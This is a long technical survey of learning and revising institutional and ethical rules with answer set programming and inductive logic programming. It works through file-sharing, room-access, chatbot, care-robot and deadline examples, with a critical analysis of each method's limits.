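### From a failed test to a proposed repair

An ASP solver tests the rules against a use case by running them on the trace with a constraint that excludes any answer set that conflicts with the required outcome. If no answer set is left, the use case has failed and revision begins. The designer can keep old use cases in the test set so that a new repair does not bring back an old fault.

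The designer also decides which rules the learner may change. By default, these are the counts-as rules and the rules that start and end fluents.

Corapi and colleagues measure the size of a change by counting steps. Each step deletes a rule, adds a fact (a rule with no conditions), or adds or deletes one condition in a rule. The *revision distance* c(T, T′) is the smallest number of steps that turns rule set T into rule set T′. Adding `not staff(P)` to the library's rule about reference books is a revision of distance 1. Adding a new rule with one condition is a revision of distance 2, because it takes one step to add the fact and another to add the condition.

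Let P be the required outcomes, B the fixed part of the program together with the traces, T the revisable rules and M the language bias. A revised rule set T′ is a solution if

- T′ ⊆ s(M);
- P is true in every answer set of B ∪ T′;
- no rule set that meets the first two conditions is closer to T.

Least change is only one possible preference among hypotheses, and the file-sharing example below shows how it can mislead.

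An ordinary ILP system adds rules and cannot edit existing ones. Corapi and colleagues get around this by rewriting each revisable rule so that adding something has the effect of an edit. Suppose the library's first rule prohibits everyone from taking out reference books, because its author forgot about staff. The rewritten version is:

```
prohibited(P,B) :- try(1,1,reference(B)),
                   not exception(1,prohibited(P,B)).
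try(1,1,reference(B)) :- reference(B), not del(1,1).
try(1,1,reference(B)) :- del(1,1).
```

The numbers stand for rule 1, condition 1. As long as the program contains no `del` facts and no exceptions, it behaves exactly as before. If the learner adds the fact `del(1,1)`, the condition always succeeds, which is the same as deleting it. If the learner adds

```
exception(1,prohibited(P,B)) :- staff(P).
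```

the prohibition no longer applies to staff.

A final step turns these additions back into normal rules. Here it would add `not staff(P)` to the prohibition. An exception with no conditions always holds, so the program deletes the rule. If an exception has several conditions, the original rule should apply whenever at least one of them fails, so the program replaces the rule with several copies, each containing the negation of one condition.

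The learner that finds the deletions, exceptions and new rules is ASPAL, short for ASP Abductive Learning. Abduction means looking for assumptions that would explain an observation. For each mode declaration, ASPAL adds a general rule to the program that stays dormant unless certain atoms are true, and the solver chooses which atoms to assume. In the file-sharing example, three atoms encode an exception for VIPs:

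```
rule(0,0,(e4,(),()))      head: an exception to rule 4
rule(0,1,(isv,(),(1)))    condition: isVIP, for the head's first variable
rule(0,2,last)            end of the rule
```

The solver looks for a set of atoms that makes all the required outcomes true, and an optimization statement makes it prefer sets that represent fewer changes to the rules. Corapi and colleagues state a theorem that such sets correspond exactly to the solutions of the learning task, so the search returns no false solutions and misses none that the language bias allows. If several revisions qualify, the designer chooses among them.

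### The file-sharing example

In the file-sharing institution, where agents must share between downloads, Alice, Bob and Charlie hold different blocks of a file. Charlie is a VIP and may download freely. The designer starts with six rules:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | A download gives the agent the block. |
| 2 | Sharing starts the agent's permission to download. |
| 3 | A misuse ends the agent's power to download. |
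| 4 | A download ends the agent's permission to download. |
| 5 | Taking a block from someone who has it counts as a download. |
| 6 | Having a block taken counts as sharing. |

Three things are wrong. Rule 4 makes no exception for VIPs. No rule defines a misuse, so the penalty in rule 3 can never take effect. And rule 5 contains a typing error. It should require that a download takes place and that the other agent has the block, but the first condition has `download(Y,Y,B)` where it needs `download(X,Y,B)`.

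The exogenous event `download(X,Y,B)` means that X takes block B from Y. With Y in both places, the rule covers only agents who download from themselves, which nobody does. No download ever counts, so nobody can break the rules. (The printed rules also leave out the power condition that the formal model puts in every counts-as rule.)

The designer's use case consists of six downloads after a start event.

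| Step | Event | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice takes x3 from Bob | no violation |
| 2 | Charlie takes x3 from Bob | not specified |
| 3 | Bob takes x1 from Alice | no violation |
| 4 | Charlie takes x1 from Alice | no violation |
| 5 | Alice takes x5 from Charlie | no violation |
| 6 | Alice takes x4 from Bob | violation |

Alice's last download is a violation because she has shared nothing since step 5. The initial rules fail to produce it, and the learner proposes two changes:

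```
terminated(perm(myDownload(X,B2)),I) :-
    not isVIP(X), occurred(myDownload(X,B),I).
occurred(myDownload(X,B),I) :-
    holdsat(hasblock(Y,B),I).
```

The VIP exception in rule 4 is right. The change to rule 5 is absurd because it removes the condition that an agent actually downloads a block, so every agent now counts as downloading every available block at every step. At step 2, for instance, only Charlie is downloading, but Alice counts as downloading both x3 and x4. Since she hasn't shared anything yet, the program records two violations against her.

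All five outcomes still match what the use case requires. Alice starts with permission at step 1. Bob has permission at step 3, and Alice at step 5, because each has just shared a block. Charlie is exempt at step 4. Step 6 is the only one of the five where the agent lacks permission.

The learner prefers this repair because it satisfies the use case with a smaller revision distance. Correcting the variable in rule 5 takes two steps, one to delete the faulty condition and one to add the right one, while deleting the condition without replacing it takes only one. Counting the VIP exception, the absurd repair has a distance of 2 and the sensible one a distance of 3.

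The designer discovers the problem by asking for a list of all the violations that the revised rules generate, and fixes it with a stricter use case. Alice's download at step 6 must be a violation, and no download by anyone may be a violation at any other step. Similarly, there must be a misuse by Alice at step 6 and none by anyone at any other step. These general requirements are as short as the original list but rule out far more.

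The next revision keeps the VIP exception in rule 4, corrects the variable in rule 5 and adds a seventh rule:

```
occurred(misuse(X),I) :-
    occurred(viol(myDownload(X,B)),I).
```

Any download that violates the rules now counts as a misuse, so the penalty in rule 3 can apply. The revision has a distance of 5 by the definition above: one step for the exception, two for the variable and two for the new rule. The solver took 23 seconds on an iMac with a dual-core processor.

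This is a single small example, and its designers knew about the faults. Still, one trace was enough to repair three different kinds of fault (a missing exception, a typing error and a missing definition). The designer had the harder task of looking at the list of violations and recognizing that most of them were wrong.

### What the convergence guarantee requires

Corapi and colleagues also guarantee that, "in the limit", the revisions converge on the intended rules as the designer supplies more use cases. This guarantee assumes ideal conditions, in which the language bias allows some rule set that meets the requirements and the designer eventually supplies a complete set of use cases, all with correct outcomes.

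Nobody could meet the second condition for a realistic institution. With only three agents and the four blocks in the use case, there are 24 possible download events, and so more than 190 million sequences of six. A designer who had already settled the right outcome for every sequence would have little need for a learner. The guarantee shows that the method is not inherently biased towards the wrong rules, but it doesn't establish how many use cases are enough. Corapi and colleagues accept that the complete set is an ideal and claim only that fuller sets give more accurate results in practice. They also suggest letting designers mark how confident they are in each use case, which would help when a required outcome might be mistaken.

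The designer also has to express outcomes in the institution's own vocabulary. A librarian can specify that Ana's loan at noon should be a violation. The loan rules may exist to shorten the waiting list for popular novels, but that aim does not hold or fail at one moment in a trace. Someone has to translate it into verdicts on particular loans before the learner can use it.

### When the participants ask for the change

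The designer in the file-sharing example repairs the rules before anyone uses them. Once a system is running, someone has to search its logs for problems. In *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020) propose that the participating software agents report problems themselves. They argue that an agent will often notice that a rule is causing trouble long before an outside observer does. They also appeal to two of the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for managing shared resources: people affected by rules should help to change them, and rules should fit local needs.

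Morris-Martin, De Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-directed Runtime Norm Synthesis*, built and tested such a system. They write the institution in InstAL, a language for institutional rules that a compiler translates into ASP, and revise it with an ILP system called XHAIL. A change goes through several stages:

1. An agent acts, runs into a problem and sends a request stating what it did, what happened, what it expected and why.
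2. A *synthesiser*, a special agent responsible for a group of participants, prepares the learning task. It uses a trace of at most seven states, namely the one in which the agent acted and up to three on either side.
3. XHAIL looks for a revision, using the same `try`, `del` and `exception` devices as before. The program generates the mode declarations automatically from the rules related to the agent's action, but a person has to mark in advance which rules are open to revision.
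4. The other synthesisers vote. Each one checks whether the agents in its own group could carry out the action successfully under the new rules.
5. If a majority approves, the proposal goes to a final approver, the *Oracle*, which compares it with a list of unacceptable revisions.

The experiments used eight agents, two synthesisers and one Oracle. The agents tried to visit every room in a building. The researchers planted a fault in the rules, ran the simulation eight times and counted the runs in which the system found the right repair.

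| Planted fault | Right repair | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The first agent to enter a room incurs a violation | delete the rule | 6 of 8 |
| No rule records that an agent who enters a room is in it | add the rule | 5 of 8 |
| The limit on a room's occupancy applies even during meetings | add an exception | 8 of 8 |
| The first fault again, plus an impossible condition in another rule | delete the rule and the condition | 8 of 8 |

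Morris-Martin and colleagues attribute the failures to incomplete traces. To learn from a bad result, a synthesiser needs both the state in which the agent acted and the next state, which shows the effect. But it has access only to states in which one of its own agents was acting. If the next agent to act belongs to the other synthesiser, the trace lacks the effect and the learner has no example. With eight agents divided evenly between the two synthesisers and acting in random order, this would happen about half the time.

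In two runs of the first experiment, XHAIL could not find a solution for this reason. In three runs of the second, some learning tasks never finished and the researchers had to stop the simulation by hand. Complete traces would avoid the problem, but they make learning considerably slower. Morris-Martin and colleagues argue that a real fault keeps causing trouble, so another request, with a better trace, will probably follow. That happened in the third experiment, where some tasks produced a bad proposal but every run eventually produced the right one. Eight runs per experiment are too few to show which repairs are harder. The fault that XHAIL twice failed to repair in the first experiment caused no failures in the fourth.

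The bad proposals in the third experiment are more worrying than the failures. When the trace was incomplete, XHAIL sometimes proposed deleting the occupancy limit. The synthesisers must have approved these proposals, because a proposal reaches the Oracle only after a majority vote. Each synthesiser checks only whether its own agents could now enter the room, and without a limit they always can, so the vote will tend to favor removing restrictions, even those that protect someone else. With two synthesisers, the majority is just the one that didn't make the proposal. The Oracle rejected the deletions only because someone had put them on its list beforehand.

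Even the right repair is rather blunt. The learned rule, in InstAL, is

```
capacityExceededViol(L) when occupancy(L,X), max(L,Y),
                             bigger(X,Y), not meeting(L);
```

so a room with a meeting in it has no limit at all. A higher limit for meetings might be more sensible, but nothing in the agents' complaints would lead the learner to it.

The agents also request revisions too readily. They always obey the rules, and they treat any violation they meet as evidence that the institution is at fault. The 2020 proposal had more selective grounds for requesting a revision, such as an agent repeatedly finding that breaking a rule is the rational choice. Morris-Martin and colleagues accept that their agents' inference is naive but say it is enough to trigger a revision, which is what they wanted to test. In a real system, however, agents that reasoned this way would treat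 a driver's speeding ticket as evidence that the speed limit is wrong.

Morris Martin's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Towards the emergence of norms in normative multiagent systems*, develops the framework at greater length. De Vos's talk in November 2025 presents the same method and applies it to the rule against entering first. The learner gets a single example, that the violation should not have occurred, and returns an exception with no conditions, which deletes the rule. The learner has no basis for a narrower exception because nothing in the example distinguishes this entry from others. De Vos lists norm evolution and self-governance among plans for future work.

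### Repairing one institution to agree with another

The same technique can be useful when two institutions have conflicting rules for the same people. Li calls a conflict *weak* when one institution permits an action that the other does not, so a person can obey both by not doing it. A conflict is *strong* when one institution requires an action that the other does not permit, so the person has to violate one rule or the other.

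In Li's example, a Castle, a Lord and a Realm each have their own rules on military service. All three oblige men over sixteen to serve once they register. The Lord and the Realm then exempt any man who is an only son, but the Castle does not. Tom, an only son, is in a strong conflict because the Castle requires him to serve and the other two no longer permit it.

A program runs each institution on the same trace, compares their fluents at every step and turns each disagreement into a negative example, so nobody has to write a use case. The designer ranks the institutions. In each conflict, the learner, an extension of ASPAL, revises the lower-ranked institution with as few changes as possible. When an institution ranks below one that it conflicts with and above another, the program can't revise it and hold it fixed at the same time, so the program resolves the conflicts over several rounds.

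If the Castle ranks lowest, adding one condition to its draft rule is enough to exempt only sons. Adding a condition that contradicts one already in the rule would be an equally small change and would also exempt Tom, but it would end the draft for everyone. Li's trace counts against this repair because it also includes Bob, who is not an only son. All three institutions oblige Bob to serve, so ending the Castle's draft would create a new conflict over him. In a shorter conference paper with the same title as the thesis, Li concedes that the learner can return several solutions, not all of them sensible.

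Legal drafting is the most natural application, since the ranking of the institutions is often already settled. *A model-based approach to the automatic revision of secondary legislation* (Li, Balke and colleagues, 2013) considers a university that has to change its studentship scheme after the government introduces new immigration rules. The university cannot revise the immigration rules, so the learner may change only the scheme.

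## How are vague codes of conduct turned into detailed rules?

Most codes of conduct are vaguer than the file-sharing institution's rules, which were precise, though some were wrong. In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (2019), Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi quote a company's customer-service code, which promises that all correspondence will be "easy to understand, professional and accurate", and ask how anyone could define that precisely enough for a program to apply it.

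Words such as "professional", "misleading" and "respectful" are *open-textured*: their meaning does not settle every case. Swearing at a customer is clearly unprofessional, but it is less clear whether an employee may truthfully tell a customer that a competitor uses poor materials. To answer such questions, a company needs intermediate rules that connect the facts of a situation to the general terms in its code. Dyoub and colleagues argue that experts cannot write all these rules in advance because they cannot foresee every situation, and that there is no agreed ethical theory from which to derive the rules.

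Their solution is to write some rules by hand and learn the rest. The clear rules go straight into an ASP program. One of them makes it unethical to give a customer incorrect information:

```
unethical(V) :- answer(V), not correct(V).
```

For the remaining rules, a person labels particular answers as ethical or unethical, and an ILP system looks for rules that connect the facts of each case to its label. The learned rules are added to the handwritten ones. The 2019 paper uses the combined program to evaluate human employees, and later papers use it to keep a customer-service chatbot from giving unethical answers.

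### A health claim without a certificate

Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2020) work through an advertising example in *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents*. A customer asks a chatbot for something to help with losing weight, and the chatbot recommends a product that it claims is a healthy way to do so. The company considers this unethical unless a verified scientific certificate supports the claim.

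During training, a person types in both sides of a conversation and judges each answer. The system translates the sentences into logical facts. These are the mode declarations:

```
modeh(unethical(+answer)).
modeb(claim(+answer)).
modeb(notclaim(+answer)).
modeb(verifiedcertificate(+answer)).
modeb(notverifiedcertificate(+answer)).
```

The learner, ILED, takes the cases one at a time and revises its rule when a new case doesn't fit.

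| Case | Makes a claim? | Has a certificate? | Trainer's label | After this case, an answer is unethical if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hair-removal product | yes | no | unethical | it is an answer |
| 2. Weight-loss product | yes | no | unethical | it is an answer |
| 3. Another weight-loss product | no | yes | not unethical | it has no certificate |
| 4. A third weight-loss product | yes | yes | not unethical | it has no certificate |
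| 5. Another hair-removal product | no | no | not unethical | it makes a claim and has no certificate |

From case 1, ILED builds the most specific rule it can, with both facts as conditions, and then looks for a simpler rule that still fits. Since no case so far includes an acceptable answer, it drops both conditions and treats every answer as unethical. It also stores the specific rule so that later revisions still cover case 1.

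Case 3 is an acceptable answer that the current rule condemns, so ILED has to restore one of the conditions. Either would exclude the case, and ILED chooses the missing certificate. That works until case 5, where the chatbot makes no claim and so needs no certificate. ILED now restores the other condition:

```
unethical(X) :- answer(X), notverifiedcertificate(X), claim(X).
```

If ILED had chosen `claim` at case 3, case 4 would have forced it to add the certificate condition, and the final rule would have been the same.

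The learned rule is sensible, but the learner had little to work out. Two yes-or-no facts can combine in only four ways, and the trainer's five cases include all four. The rule therefore summarizes the trainer's verdicts. It applies to new products, but only to combinations of facts that the trainer has already judged.

The last revision also depends on the trainer separately entering case 5's missing certificate as a fact. The background knowledge defines `notverifiedcertificate` only for answers that make a claim. Under that definition alone, case 5 would not count as lacking a certificate, the earlier rule would already give the right verdict, and ILED would not add `claim`.

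Once the rule is in place, the program's answer set contains both the verdict and the facts behind it, so the interface can show the user that an answer is unethical because it claims a product is healthy without a verified certificate to support the claim.

Another handwritten rule classifies an answer as ethical whenever the program cannot show that it is unethical. This default is lenient for a program with so few rules. After the program has learned from these five cases, the chatbot could insult a customer and still pass, as long as it said nothing incorrect and made no uncertified claims.

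### Learning all at once or case by case

Before ILED, Dyoub and colleagues used XHAIL, the system that later revised the rules about entering rooms. Their example is an employee who tells a customer that a product is environmentally friendly when this has nothing to do with what the customer asked. The company regards this as a breach of honesty, because the employee is using a sensitive slogan to attract the customer. XHAIL receives three unethical answers and two acceptable ones, and learns in three steps:

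1. *Abduction.* It lists the conclusions that the rules will have to produce, here that each of the three answers is unethical.
2. *Deduction.* For each conclusion, it builds the most specific rule that the mode declarations and the facts allow.
3. *Induction.* It removes as many conditions and rules as it can while still fitting all the examples.

The paper reports this rule:

```
unethical(V) :- sensitiveSlogan(V), not_relevant(V), answer(V).
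```

According to the paper's description of step 3, the rule should have been shorter. All three unethical answers are irrelevant and contain a sensitive slogan, while the two acceptable answers are relevant and contain no such slogan, so either condition alone would separate them. Keeping both makes a better rule, since a customer who asks about a product's environmental impact should get an answer. But the examples include no such customer, so the learner doesn't need both conditions to fit them.

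XHAIL took 1.7 seconds to learn this rule on a laptop. Dyoub and colleagues then added examples of two more kinds of misconduct, disclosing one client's information to another without authorization and speaking badly of a competitor. Learning all three rules took 9.4 seconds, and the induction step alone went from 0.06 to 8.8 seconds. (The printed confidentiality rule prohibits telling clients about themselves, presumably because of a misprinted variable.)

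XHAIL slows down because it builds its specific rules from all the positive examples at once and then searches for a complete set of rules. It also has to start again whenever someone adds a case. Dyoub and colleagues wanted an agent that could keep learning from customers and adapt as ethical standards change, so they moved to ILED. Their reasons are good, but neither this paper nor the one that introduced ILED later in 2019 compares the two systems on the same cases. In 2020 they named ILASP as the next system to try, but in their 2022 care-robot paper they went back to XHAIL. Its poor scaling hardly matters there, since it processes only six observations at a time.

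### The care robot and its ethical teacher

*Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior Under the Supervision of an Ethical Teacher* (Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri, 2022) applies the method to Hal, an imagined robot in a care home. Carla, a resident, asks Hal to take some insulin from another resident, Dave. Hal has never faced this situation, so it asks Robin, the ethical teacher, whether it would be all right. Robin asks whether Hal knows if Dave is diabetic, because if he is, taking his insulin could harm him.

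With Robin's help, Hal labels six observations. In three of them, Hal knows that the person is not diabetic, and taking the insulin is acceptable. In the other three, Hal has no such information, and taking it is unethical. With slightly simplified names, XHAIL learns:

```
unethical(take_insulin_from,P,T) :-
    not notdiabetic(P,T), person(P), time(T).
```

Because of the double negative, taking insulin from person P at time T is unethical unless Hal knows that P is not diabetic, so Hal may not take it when P's diagnosis is unknown. If the condition were `diabetic(P,T)` instead, Hal could take insulin from anyone whose diagnosis was missing from the records. The cautious version is better because a mistake could kill Dave.

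Besides supplying labels, Robin identifies the fact on which the decision will depend by asking about diabetes. The mode declarations offer the learner no other fact, such as whether Dave agrees or how badly Carla needs the insulin. The learned rule allows Hal to take a non-diabetic resident's insulin without asking.

The other case takes place during the COVID-19 pandemic. Dave wants Hal to go with him to the bar for a coffee, and Robin explains that this would be unethical if Dave has tested positive. From six more observations, XHAIL learns that it is unethical to help a resident go out at time T if the resident is positive at time T. In a hypothetical follow-up, Hal applies this rule to Sara, who tested positive two days earlier and wants to go to the gym, so Hal refuses and explains why.

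The refusal doesn't follow from the rule, because the rule requires a positive result at the same time as the outing, and nothing in the background knowledge says that Sara's result still holds two days later. The training observations include a resident who is positive at time 2 and whose outing at time 3 is acceptable. To refuse Sara, Hal needs another rule about how long a positive result counts, and somebody would have to write that rule or teach it to Hal.

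### What does the learner add?

Someone who has chosen `claim` and `verifiedcertificate` as the relevant facts has nearly written the rule about health claims. Dyoub and colleagues write this rule by hand to illustrate ASP, shortly before they show ILED learning it.

Dyoub and colleagues say the learner finds how the facts of a case relate to its ethical evaluation, which experts cannot spell out in advance. They consider this more general than the Andersons' approach because it can produce rules for a domain that has none and does not require anyone to score duties. They doubt that anyone can measure the importance of a duty on a scale from −2 to 2. That doubt is reasonable, but they also describe the Andersons' systems as choosing the action with the highest weighted sum of duties. This is true of an early program called W.D., but not of MedEthEx and GenEth, which learn minimum differences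 between actions.

Their answer would be convincing in a domain with dozens of potentially relevant facts, where people can judge cases but can't tell which combinations of facts their judgments depend on. The examples are all simpler than that. The certificate rule involves two facts and the insulin rule one, and in each case a person has already worked out which facts matter.

The larger difficulty is that the predicates tend to be vague too. The method makes real progress when it replaces "Is this answer honest?" with "Does this answer have a certificate?", which is much easier to answer. But someone still has to decide what is `relevant` in the slogan example and what counts as `badinfo` in the competitor example.

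In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) give the example of teaching a chatbot what makes marketing misleading. They offer ILED three possible conditions: the answer lacks supporting evidence, spreads a false belief or exploits emotions. After four cases, ILED has learned two rules, one against answers without evidence and one against answers that spread a false belief. Exploiting emotions appears in neither rule, because the trainer accepts an answer that exploits emotions without spreading a false belief.

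But the paper introduces the example by saying it is unethical to manipulate customers by deliberately provoking fear, sadness or rage. Either the trainer's label is wrong or `exploitEmotions` also covers harmless appeals to emotion. Someone still has to decide where persuasion becomes manipulation, because the code left this kind of question open.

The labels also reflect the company's point of view. In the competitor example, a customer asks about a cheaper rival product, and the employee replies that the rival uses substandard materials. Dyoub and colleagues assume this is true but still label the answer unethical, because speaking badly of competitors is unprofessional. Many customers would want to know about the materials. As a check on the rules, the researchers propose that competent judges or ethicists either write them or approve the learned ones by consensus.

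### Evidence and later work

The four papers illustrate their methods with examples, but none tests its learned rules on cases kept back from training or on real conversations. Each example worked out in full has five or six labelled cases. Dyoub and colleagues call their experiment preliminary and leave the use of a real chat to future work. Three years later, Dyoub and colleagues still describe the shortage of examples as a major challenge, and plan to collect a large set of scenarios for training and evaluating the robot. Until someone tests the rules on new cases, nobody knows how often they would be right about an answer that the trainer had not anticipated.

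The group has continued to develop the idea. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (2021) presents a prototype that checks customer-service chats, whether by people or machines, against a company's code of conduct. *Towards practical ethics for AI* (Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues, 2026) reviews two decades of machine ethics and proposes a modular framework for deriving practical rules from experience, illustrated with a couple of medical case studies.

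*fEDM+* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2026) instead combines an assessment of ethical risk with decision rules in fuzzy logic, where a statement can be true to a degree. Fuzzy logic may suit open-textured terms better than yes-or-no predicates do, since one advertisement can be more misleading than another. But someone would still have to decide how misleading each advertisement is, which is close to the scoring of duties that Dyoub and Lisi criticized in the Andersons' work.

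## Can obligations with deadlines be learned from records of events?

Most of the rules so far depend on what is true when someone acts, but a person can miss a deadline by doing nothing. For example, a customer who hasn't paid a bill due on Monday has broken a rule by Tuesday, even if the log for both days is empty. To learn such a rule, a system has to connect one event, such as a delivery, with the absence of a later one, such as a payment.

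### A deadline in the event calculus

The event calculus, which Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986, is a logic for working out what is true at each moment from a record of events. Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras (2016), in *Online Learning of Event Definitions*, use a simple version with two general rules:

```
holdsAt(F,T+1) :- initiatedAt(F,T).
holdsAt(F,T+1) :- holdsAt(F,T), not terminatedAt(F,T).
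```

A fluent F starts to hold one step after an event initiates it and persists until an event terminates it. The rest of the program specifies which events initiate and terminate which fluents.

Suppose a shop requires customers to pay within D steps of delivery. With N for the order number, the rules are:

```
initiatedAt(must_pay(N),T)  :- happensAt(delivery(N),T).
terminatedAt(must_pay(N),T) :- happensAt(payment(N),T).
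violation(N,T+D+1) :- happensAt(delivery(N),T), limit(D),
                      holdsAt(must_pay(N),T+D+1).
```

Delivery starts the obligation, payment ends it, and a violation occurs if the obligation still holds after the deadline. The program checks for this at step T+D+1 because a payment at the last permitted step, T+D, ends the obligation one step later.

Suppose the learner has these rules but not the limit. It has two histories, each with a delivery at step 0. In one, the customer pays at step 2, and the shop labels the history compliant. In the other, the customer pays at step 4, and the shop labels it a violation.

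| Limit | Payment at step 2 | Payment at step 4 | Fits both labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | violation | violation | no |
| 2 | compliant | violation | yes |
| 3 | compliant | violation | yes |
| 4 | compliant | compliant | no |

Time limits of two and three steps both fit the records, and the two hypotheses are equally short. More customers who pay at step 2 or step 4 would not help. Only a payment at step 3 can distinguish the two hypotheses, so the most useful examples are the ones closest to the deadline.

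A third log records a delivery at step 0 and stops after step 1, with no payment. The customer may have paid at step 2 or never, so the log doesn't show whether there was a breach. Negation as failure makes mistakes easy here, because it treats an unrecorded payment as one that was never made. If the log is labelled a violation, the limit must be zero, which contradicts the first history. A compliant label fits every limit of one step or more, so it doesn't help decide between two and three. It is best to leave the outcome of such a log unspecified, which a use case allows.

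### Learning from compliant and non-compliant histories

Riguzzi, in *Learning Social Integrity Constraints*, treats each complete history as one example, labelled compliant or non-compliant. The learner looks for integrity constraints, which are rules of the form "if these events happen, this other event must (or must not) happen". A history is compliant if it satisfies every constraint and non-compliant if it breaks at least one. The method works as follows:

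1. Start with a constraint that no history can satisfy.
2. Loosen it step by step, by adding a condition to the "if" part, adding an alternative to the "then" part or relaxing the timing, until every compliant history satisfies it and some non-compliant ones still do not.
3. Keep the constraint, set aside the non-compliant histories that it excludes, and start again with the rest.

Riguzzi tried this on histories from a cervical cancer screening programme, 344 compliant and 525 non-compliant, built from 15 kinds of event. In 40 minutes, the learner found seven constraints that classify all 869 histories correctly. One constraint alone excludes 456 of the 525 non-compliant histories. It requires an invitation to be followed at the very next step by either a Pap test or a refusal.

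This is an obligation with a time limit, learned from labelled histories. But the language bias allowed only two kinds of timing for a required event, exactly one step later or more than one step later, so the learner could not have learned "within three steps". The steps in Riguzzi's sample history also only number the events, so a woman who takes the test a year after her invitation still complies if nothing else happened in between. A history that breaks off after the invitation counts as non-compliant. Riguzzi reports how well the constraints fit the histories they were learned from, but not how well they fit new ones.

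A second experiment, on an auction with a real deadline, used 324 compliant histories and 3,676 randomly generated non-compliant ones. The auction's opening message gives the times when bidding ends and when answers are due, and Riguzzi's example constraint requires the auctioneer to tell each bidder "win" or "lose" between those two times. Since the message contains the deadline, a learner only has to compare times, not work out a number like the shop's limit. Riguzzi gives no accuracy for this experiment.

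The constraint language can also express a fixed time limit. Riguzzi's later slides, *Temporal Aspects of Inductive Logic Programming*, give an example: if Bob does one action before time 10, then either Alice must do a second action afterwards or Mary must not do a third for the next nine steps. If Bob acts at step 2 and Alice does nothing, Mary breaks the constraint by acting at step 6 but not by acting at step 14. This constraint illustrates the language, but the learner did not find it.

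### Learning what starts and ends a fluent

Integrity constraints apply to a history as a whole. Event-calculus rules also specify what holds at each step, but they are harder to learn because the data never contain `initiatedAt` or `terminatedAt`. For example, if a fluent is false at step 9 and true at step 10 in a log, the learner has to infer that something initiated it at step 9.

*Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming* (Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras, 2014) introduces ILED, the learner that Dyoub and colleagues later used for their chatbot. ILED infers the missing facts by abduction, as XHAIL does, and then generalizes from them. It reads the data in windows and stores a compressed summary of the examples that each rule covers, so a revision needs at most one pass over the old data.

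The task was to recognise events rather than learn norms. In the CAVIAR dataset, actors walk, meet and fight in a public space, and annotators have marked who is doing what in each video frame. The learner has to find rules for joint activities, such as "two people start moving together when both are walking, close to each other and in similar directions". The labels describe what the annotators saw, and no norm requires or forbids moving together.

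ILED reached about 99.8% precision (the share of its detections that were right) and 99.8% recall (the share of real cases that it detected) on 1,000 time points chosen to be free of labelling errors. With windows of 50 time points, it took 23 seconds, while XHAIL took 26 minutes and scored very slightly higher. On harder synthetic data, ILED's precision fell to 58% and its recall to 72%, and XHAIL reached only 64% and 72% after almost six hours.

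A second application, based on public transport in Helsinki, comes closer to a norm with a deadline. A bus becomes "non-punctual" when it enters a stop late or leaves one early. But the input already contains the events "entered late" and "left early", so something else has already compared the bus with its timetable. When ILED learned nine related definitions at once from 20 examples, precision and recall were only about 60 to 65%. Katzouris and colleagues then had it learn the simpler definitions first and removed irrelevant conditions from the language bias. ILED then fitted all 50,000 examples perfectly, but these were the same examples it had learned from.

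ILED assumes that the labels contain no mistakes. OLED, the system in the 2016 paper, drops this assumption and reads each example only once. It starts with a rule that has no conditions and keeps a running score for each condition it might add. It commits to the best candidate once that candidate's lead over the second best exceeds

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ),

where n is the number of examples seen and δ is the accepted risk of choosing wrongly. With the value that Katzouris and colleagues used, δ = 0.00001, a lead of 0.1 takes about 580 examples to confirm and a lead of 0.05 about 2,300. (When two candidates are nearly tied, OLED eventually takes the leader anyway.) The table gives results for 25,738 examples from CAVIAR, tested on data kept back from training. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and a perfect score is 1.

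| Rules | F1, moving together | F1, meeting | Training time for each activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 0.751 | 0.762 | none |
| Written by hand, with learned weights | 0.890 | 0.863 | 19 to 28 minutes |
| Learned by XHAIL | 0.841 | 0.861 | about 2 hours |
| Learned by OLED | 0.812 | 0.836 | 12 to 23 seconds |

OLED is slightly less accurate but much faster. It also beat the plain handwritten rules on the full dataset of 282,067 examples, by 0.732 to 0.677 for moving together and 0.792 to 0.735 for meeting. Still, the best scores in the table came from handwritten rules that a program had weighted. *Online Learning Probabilistic Event Calculus Theories in Answer Set Programming* (2021) describes a later system in the same line that learns both the rules and their weights.

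OLED and ILED can both miss rules with deadlines because each examines only part of the record at a time. Each OLED example covers two consecutive time points, and ILED cannot connect events that fall into different windows. If the delivery is in one window and the missed payment in another, neither system can find the rule. Larger windows would help ILED but make learning slower. A designer could also add a counter to the data, such as "three steps since delivery", so that each time point contains all the relevant information, but the designer would have to decide in advance that time since delivery matters.

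Meli, Sridharan and Fiorini (2021), in *Inductive learning of answer set programs for autonomous surgical task planning*, used ILP to learn event-calculus rules with delays of any length between actions and their effects. In 1,000 simulated scenarios of ring transfer, a standard training exercise for surgical robots, the learned rules performed significantly better than handwritten ones, particularly on the time needed to compute a plan. These rules describe how the task works, not what anyone ought to do, and a physical delay is easier to learn than a deadline. If an effect always comes three steps after the action, a learner can find the delay from one clean observation. People who obey a three-step deadline may act at any step up to the third, and if they all act early, a learner can't tell from the data where the limit is.

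### Revising prohibitions from traffic data

A log that stops early can show a breach of a prohibition, but not of an unfinished obligation. If drivers may not exceed 70 km/h between the second and seventh kilometres of a road, a car doing 90 at the fourth has broken the rule, even if the log ends there. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2022) revise norms of this kind without ILP in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*. A norm has three parts: a condition that brings it into force, a prohibited state and a deadline that ends it. A trace violates the norm if the prohibited state occurs with or after the condition and before the deadline. The deadline is a state, such as reaching the seventh kilometre, not a length of time.

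Dell'Anna and colleagues label each journey by whether its results serve the purpose of the norm. They don't translate that purpose into verdicts on particular acts, as the library had to. In their simulation, a journey is good if the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stay below 100 grams per second and it covers the ten kilometres in under 450 seconds. The revision program receives only the labels, with no information about emissions or travel time.

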